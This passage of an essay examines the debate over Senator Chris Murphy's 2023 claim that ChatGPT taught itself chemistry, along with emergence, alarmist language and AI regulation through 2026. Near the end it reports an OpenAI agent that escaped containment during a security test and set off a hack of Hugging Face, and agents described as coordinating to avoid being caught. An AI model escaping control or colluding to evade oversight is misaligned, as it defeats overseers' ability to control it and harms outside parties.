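Krakauer and colleagues, who include Melanie Mitchell, think both sides have been arguing about the wrong thing. In physics, they write, emergence does not have to be sudden. Engineers can describe how water flows using its mass and pressure, without tracking any molecules, and fluidity is emergent because this simpler description works. On this view, even a sharp rise in test scores cannot establish that an LLM has an emergent ability. Researchers have to look inside the network and find a simpler structure that accounts for the ability.

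Krakauer and colleagues consider one candidate for emergence in some detail. Researchers trained a small model, OthelloGPT, only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. A later study argued that this was really a large "bag of heuristics". Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the model uses the representation to choose its moves.

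They are also suspicious of emergence claims about any system that takes in large amounts of knowledge from outside. Developers feed an LLM an enormous amount of human writing, whereas nobody puts a quartz crystal's electrical properties into its atoms. The more of the world that writing already describes, the less surprising the model's abilities are. They suggest that training on language has perhaps "implicitly 'programmed'" LLMs. This partly answers Murphy's statement that nobody programmed ChatGPT to learn chemistry, which Mitchell did not address in 2023. But it stretches the meaning of "programmed" a long way, since the people who wrote web pages about chemistry were not knowingly programming anything.

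The strict definition is useful to scientists, but it doesn't resolve Harris and Raskin's worry. An ability could appear suddenly and surprise the model's developers without counting as emergent under that definition.

### Not intended, not predicted, not in the data

People who call an ability emergent may mean that nobody intended it, that nobody predicted it, or that it was not in the training data. These claims are independent, and they are not equally true of ChatGPT's chemistry.

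As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, nobody intended ChatGPT to learn chemistry specifically. It is unclear whether anyone could have predicted that it would, because neither Murphy nor Harris pointed to a plot of chemistry scores against model size, which the 2022 definition of emergence requires. The closest example in this literature is a BIG-Bench test on the periodic table, which Schaeffer and colleagues reproduce as a published example of an emergent ability, but it is far from research chemistry. Raskin's remark that people found the knowledge only after release suggests that nobody had looked for it, not that it was unpredictable. Murphy's "It wasn't built into the model" naturally reads as a claim that the chemistry was not in the data, which is false.

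Three weeks after the tweet, the 16 April episode of "60 Minutes" on CBS mixed the three claims together for a much larger audience. AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* (2023) reports that the correspondent Scott Pelley said a machine had "taught itself how to speak to humans like a peer". Pelley also said that Google had not trained one of its programs to know Bengali, but that the program had "adapted on its own" to questions in the language. James Manyika, a Google vice president, added that with very little prompting it could now translate "all of Bengali".

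Margaret Mitchell (not the Melanie Mitchell who answered Murphy), a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face and a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, checked this against Google's own paper on the program, an LLM called PaLM. According to BuzzFeed News, she found that Bengali made up 0.026% of PaLM's training data. Even this small share would come to 78 million tokens in a training run as long as GPT-3's, which covered 300 billion. She wrote that an AI cannot speak "well-formed languages that you've never had access to".

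Google replied that it had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. Its spokesman, Jason Post, said the company had trained the model to complete sentences in many languages but not to translate or answer questions, and that the model had learned to do those things "on its own". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said a year earlier that PaLM had never seen matching sentences in Bengali and English. If so, its translations were a real achievement that nobody had specifically trained it for. But saying that nobody intended the ability is different from saying that the data contained no Bengali, as Pelley had told viewers. Bender asked how anyone had tested "all of Bengali", and Manyika did not explain this in his statement.

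The idea that AI systems teach themselves languages was still circulating in 2025, when the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman used it in columns on AI. Melanie Mitchell responded that September in a newsletter post, "Magical Thinking on AI". According to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*, she wrote that training data could explain such examples and that others had already debunked them. The Decoder does not name the languages, so Friedman may have meant a case other than the Bengali one.

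## Whether alarmist language helps or harms AI regulation

In his reply to the researchers, Murphy came close to arguing that his tweet drew attention to a real problem even if it was false. He accused them of making regulation less likely by ridiculing the tweet, while they thought statements like his would hurt the chances of good regulation.

### The critics' argument

Across separate posts and interviews that week, the critics argued that claims like Murphy's overstate what AI systems do, shift responsibility from companies to machines, and draw attention away from present harms. They also argued that all of this suits the companies.

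Melanie Mitchell was the most forceful in criticizing Murphy's tweet as overstated. She was right about the word "decided", although one tweet is little evidence about alarming claims in general. Mitchell also thought that overstatement does practical harm, because people already trust these systems too much and attribute agency to them that they don't have.

Bender asked in Gizmodo who was accountable when ChatGPT put out "non-information". She said OpenAI "would like to say they aren't" but the government could say otherwise. If a senator describes the program as acting on its own, such a denial sounds more plausible.

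Venkatasubramanian told VentureBeat that fear of generative AI was "preventing us from actually engaging with the real issues", such as the unequal tax audits. He also mentioned reports that ChatGPT might be used on suicide hotlines, and said that any system in that role needed strict rules. West's example, in Gizmodo, was the whole AI boom's dependence on "a small handful of firms". Mitchell listed present harms including racial and gender bias, unreliable text, mass-produced disinformation and corporate secrecy.

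Bender said in The Daily Beast's *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren’t Ready for the AI Boom* that the sellers of these systems, notably OpenAI, "would rather have policymakers worried about doomsday scenarios". Mitchell, more cautiously, reported an argument that public fear is useful to the companies "to a degree", because a frightening product also sounds like a powerful one that businesses would be foolish not to buy.

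Venkatasubramanian alleged an organised campaign, which he suspected was meant to make people react to sentient AI and ignore the real problems. He thought Murphy had fallen into a trap and had not meant to deceive anyone. But he weakened his argument by conceding that ChatGPT had made the whole country share worries he and his colleagues had held for a decade, and that this greater concern was good.

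### The week of the tweet

Murphy was one of many people raising the alarm that week. On 24 March, two days before his tweet, Harris and Raskin published a New York Times opinion piece with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, warning that AI released irresponsibly threatened the "foundations of our society", as Fortune (2023) reported. Venkatasubramanian probably had this piece in mind when he complained about opinion pieces. It supports his suspicion that the same few people were behind much of the alarm, though here too they acted openly.

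*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. By 29 March it had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Kahn (2023). They wrote that labs were racing to build "powerful digital minds" that not even their creators could understand or reliably control.

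Mitchell agreed with parts of the letter but did not sign it. Among other things, she objected to its statement that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". The letter supports this with a paper by Microsoft researchers and OpenAI's technical report. Mitchell pointed out that outsiders could not reproduce the Microsoft experiments because they had no access to the version of GPT-4 used.

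The letter's first reference was to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of LLMs by Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four responded on 31 March with the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the DAIR Institute, which Gebru founded. They accused the signatories of fearmongering and of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to machines. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. They wanted regulation to make companies disclose their training data and the design of their models, and to prevent exploitative labour practices.

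The two sides wanted many of the same rules. The four researchers said they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations and had proposed some themselves, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. The signatories also asked for outside audits and liability when AI causes harm, close to what Bender had wanted from Congress. When Fox asked the institute whether it cared about present harms, the institute pointed to a page listing discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power. The charge of distraction is therefore harder to sustain against the letter than against Murphy's tweet, which proposed no measures.

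Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superhuman AI for decades, did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published by TIME, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that he expected superhuman AI to kill everyone. He wanted governments to shut down all large training runs, if necessary by bombing data centres that broke the ban. A Fox News correspondent then put his prediction to the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre. She made no commitment, replying that there was a "comprehensive process in place" and that she had nothing else to share.

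Steven Levy of Wired attended Harris and Raskin's presentation and criticized it that month in a column titled "How to Start an AI Panic", according to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI*. Levy agreed that companies should release AI thoughtfully, but found it "hard to think clearly if it’s presented as the apocalypse", as quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*.

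Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about moral panics over technology, attacked the talk in more detail after Harris shared the video in April. In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, she accused the speakers of frightening people for a living and of distracting them from deepfakes, bias and poor security. Her main example was their claim, made three times, that half of more than 700 leading researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI.

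Weiss-Blatt calls Harris's claim about the survey false. The survey had 738 respondents, but only 162 answered the question about humans losing control of AI, and it seems that 81 of them, exactly half, put the chance at 10% or more. Harris therefore had the right proportion but applied it to the wrong group. If the 162 were a random selection of researchers, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points, which is tolerable. They probably were not, because only 17% of the researchers contacted responded to the survey at all. The question also covered "permanent and severe disempowerment", whereas Harris tweeted only about the chance that "EVERYONE DIES". Weiss-Blatt was right that Harris had misrepresented the survey, although the corrected figure is still worrying.

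### Whether extreme risks crowd out present ones

In 2023 the critics offered no measurements to support their claim that alarmist language distracts from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments. Except for a control group, which saw no headlines, each participant saw five news headlines with opening lines, all about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, all about its immediate harms or all about its benefits. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was and how much it would matter.

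The table shows how reading about existential risk changed people's ratings, compared with the control group.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

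Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, so some differences would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the two increases in the first row and the +0.18 below them remained significant. The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (*p* = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05) but did not recur in the larger Study 3. In that study, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

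The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about bias or misinformation. They are weaker evidence about Congress, because a survey participant can rate two dangers equally high, but a senator who spends time on one has less time for the other. Venkatasubramanian was complaining about how policymakers spend their time, which the experiments did not measure. The experiments also tested a single exposure, while he alleged a campaign.

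Some hearings suggest that lawmakers use extreme warnings to argue for broader rules. At a July 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal cited warnings about AI-designed diseases and interference with nuclear weapons along with job losses, and asked for a new regulatory agency to deal with all of them, according to his office.

### Whether fear suits the companies

The evidence that companies profit from fear is mostly circumstantial. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he was a little scared of his company's technology. A guest on Tech Policy Press argued that such remarks helped OpenAI look like an authority and steer the conversation, but could not quite say whether anyone had planned this.

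When the industry argued against regulation, however, it mostly appealed to fear of China. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025, the chief executive of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win the "AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In an essay opposing safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen had earlier called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said in an interview quoted by NonZero that the easiest way for American companies to avoid regulation was to say "But China!"

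Bender came to a similar view. In Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *OpenAI Does a Sinophobia*, written in the summer of 2025, she objected to the common claim that any American regulation would hinder companies competing with China, and said that OpenAI's reports on Chinese misuse of its products helped its lobbying. She and Tegmark had taken opposite sides on the pause letter. Her 2023 claim that companies wanted lawmakers to worry about doomsday now looks too narrow, since warnings about China served the companies at least as well.

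### Murphy's argument

Murphy argued that a legislator can judge what a technology will do to people without using engineers' terms, and that ridicule scares legislators away from regulating. He is usually right about the terms. Members of Congress regulate medicines without knowing how a drug binds to its target. But some mistakes affect what a law should contain. It is unclear whom to hold liable if a program decided to publish dangerous chemistry, but fairly obvious if OpenAI released it.

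Broussard thought legislators have to make such mistakes in public. She granted that people believing AI models were "becoming human" could be a problem, but saw the dispute as a chance for everyone to learn how the systems work and what biases they have.

Murphy was wrong about his critics' motives, as Mitchell said, because many of them wanted regulation too. But people who favour regulation can still discourage it, and others did use the charge of panic to oppose new laws. Five weeks after the tweet, Grady and Castro (2023) wrote in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, published by the think tank Center for Data Innovation, that policymakers should "hit pause on any new legislation" aimed at generative AI until the "hysteria" had passed. In October 2025 the White House adviser David Sacks blamed the AI company Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" and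 accused it of "fear-mongering", the word Venkatasubramanian had applied to Murphy's comments. Pietsch (2025) reported the remarks in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

None of this shows that ridicule stopped anyone from regulating. It certainly did not silence Murphy.

### Murphy after 2023

In a June 2025 essay, Murphy called it a "fraud" to say that regulation would cost America the AI race with China. He argued that America needed regulation to win, a position Axios (2025) noted was less popular in Washington at the time. The essay also corrected the worst fault of his tweet, which had described the chatbot as the one acting. Murphy now wrote that companies were racing to deploy "job-killing AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI able to do most of what people can). Perrigo (2025) quotes the phrase in a *TIME100 AI 2025* profile and calls Murphy a key voice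 on an issue few in Congress spoke about. Murphy told Perrigo that taking the threat to jobs seriously would be "good politics", so conviction may not have been his only motive.

Later that year Senator Chris Murphy told an audience in Paris that the Trump administration was "fully captured by the AI industry". He also acknowledged the technology's "enormous practical upsides", as his office recorded in *Murphy Delivers Speech on Dangers of Unregulated AI During CODEL to Europe*.

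In 2023 Murphy denied that he was talking about AI destroying humanity, but he was still using alarmist language in 2025. On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack companies and governments with little human help. According to Transformer's *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on*, Murphy told people to wake up and warned, "This is going to destroy us - sooner than we think", unless regulation became a national priority.

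Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that Murphy was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. LeCun accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, regulated out of existence. The Stack quotes the reply, and The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports the exchange.

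LeCun had some grounds for suspicion. Security specialists complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses or file signatures, that would let others check its account or defend themselves. But he was not neutral, since Meta released the kind of models he was defending. Two senators, the Democrat Maggie Hassan and the Republican Joni Ernst, took the report seriously enough to write to the national cyber director about it, according to Hassan's office. Later evidence also made Anthropic's general warning look less like salesmanship. In 2026 its model Mythos was finding flaws in Microsoft's code at an unprecedented rate, and a Microsoft manager told engineers that it had lived up to the hype, according to a recording viewed by ProPublica.

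LeCun's theory also conflicts with Bender's. Bender thought companies encouraged talk of doomsday to keep lawmakers away from useful rules, while LeCun thought Anthropic encouraged fear to get rules that would hurt its competitors. Both could be right about different companies, but someone who accepts both theories without specifying which company each applies to can treat any warning as proof that a company is trying to manipulate regulation.

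In 2026 Murphy turned to more immediate matters. He joined Senator Brian Schatz in introducing a bill to undo Trump's executive order against state AI laws, according to Murphy's office. At a hearing on schools, he proposed that experts approve AI products before teachers use them. He said children had "outsourced" critical thinking, friendship and even moral advice to AI, a more specific version of the worry about outsourcing he had fallen back on in 2023.

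Senator Chris Murphy also said at the hearing that there was no way "to overhype the damage" AI had already done to children's ability to succeed. The transcript from his office includes testimony that counters this claim. Erin Mote, a witness he had just praised, told him that students improved by about 4.5 percentage points when they worked with a person alone, and by 10 when AI supported that person.

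### The incidents and bills of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped containment during a security test. The agent set off a hack of Hugging Face, where Margaret Mitchell worked when she criticised the pause letter. Within days a Democrat and a Republican in the House proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down dangerous models. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) also reports a bipartisan bill from six House members that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

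Murphy had described something different in 2023, when ChatGPT could only answer its users. But his warning that the country was unprepared holds up better than his claim that ChatGPT taught itself chemistry. Venkatasubramanian had contrasted present harms with "a hypothetical that might be coming", and by the summer of 2026 one such hypothetical had happened to a company.

The incident also tested Bender's point about responsibility. In a letter to the Guardian, *Don't blame AI for the Iran school bombing*, Felicity Mellor of Imperial College London objected to reports that AI agents had "connived" and "confessed". If a company put fast cars on the road without proper brakes, she wrote, nobody would accuse the cars of conniving. Senator Blumenthal used much the same language in his letter to Altman, which describes agents that were concerned about being caught and coordinated to avoid it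 (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). He nevertheless put every question to OpenAI and demanded mandatory independent audits. His letter shows that people can describe a machine as an actor and still blame its maker, though Murphy's tweet only did the first.

Members of Congress also kept addressing present harms. In the month of the kill-switch proposal, Senator Ed Markey announced bills on biased algorithms, chatbots, workplace surveillance and data centres (Stan, 2026, *Ed Markey's AI accountability bills take on Big Tech*). In September, senators moved to make certain AI companies disclose more, with the Federal Trade Commission enforcing the rules (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). On a single day in October, one Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers and another published a plan for "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *House,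 Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The critics had asked for transparency and liability in 2023, and lawmakers were now proposing both amid far more alarm than Murphy had caused.

Alarm has led to proposals more readily than to laws, though. Senator Ruben Gallego asked for a select committee on AI after a former Anthropic researcher warned that the industry's course could destroy humanity, according to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. On 20 November, Senate Democrats were still debating how to set up guardrails quickly in the next Congress, the Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026).

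The one measure that had a plausible chance of passing before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" attempt to control what AI adds to household electricity bills, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). It dealt with a present harm that legislators could discuss without knowing how a language model works. The critics could blame the delay on distraction and Murphy could blame it on ridicule, but neither explanation fits this measure.
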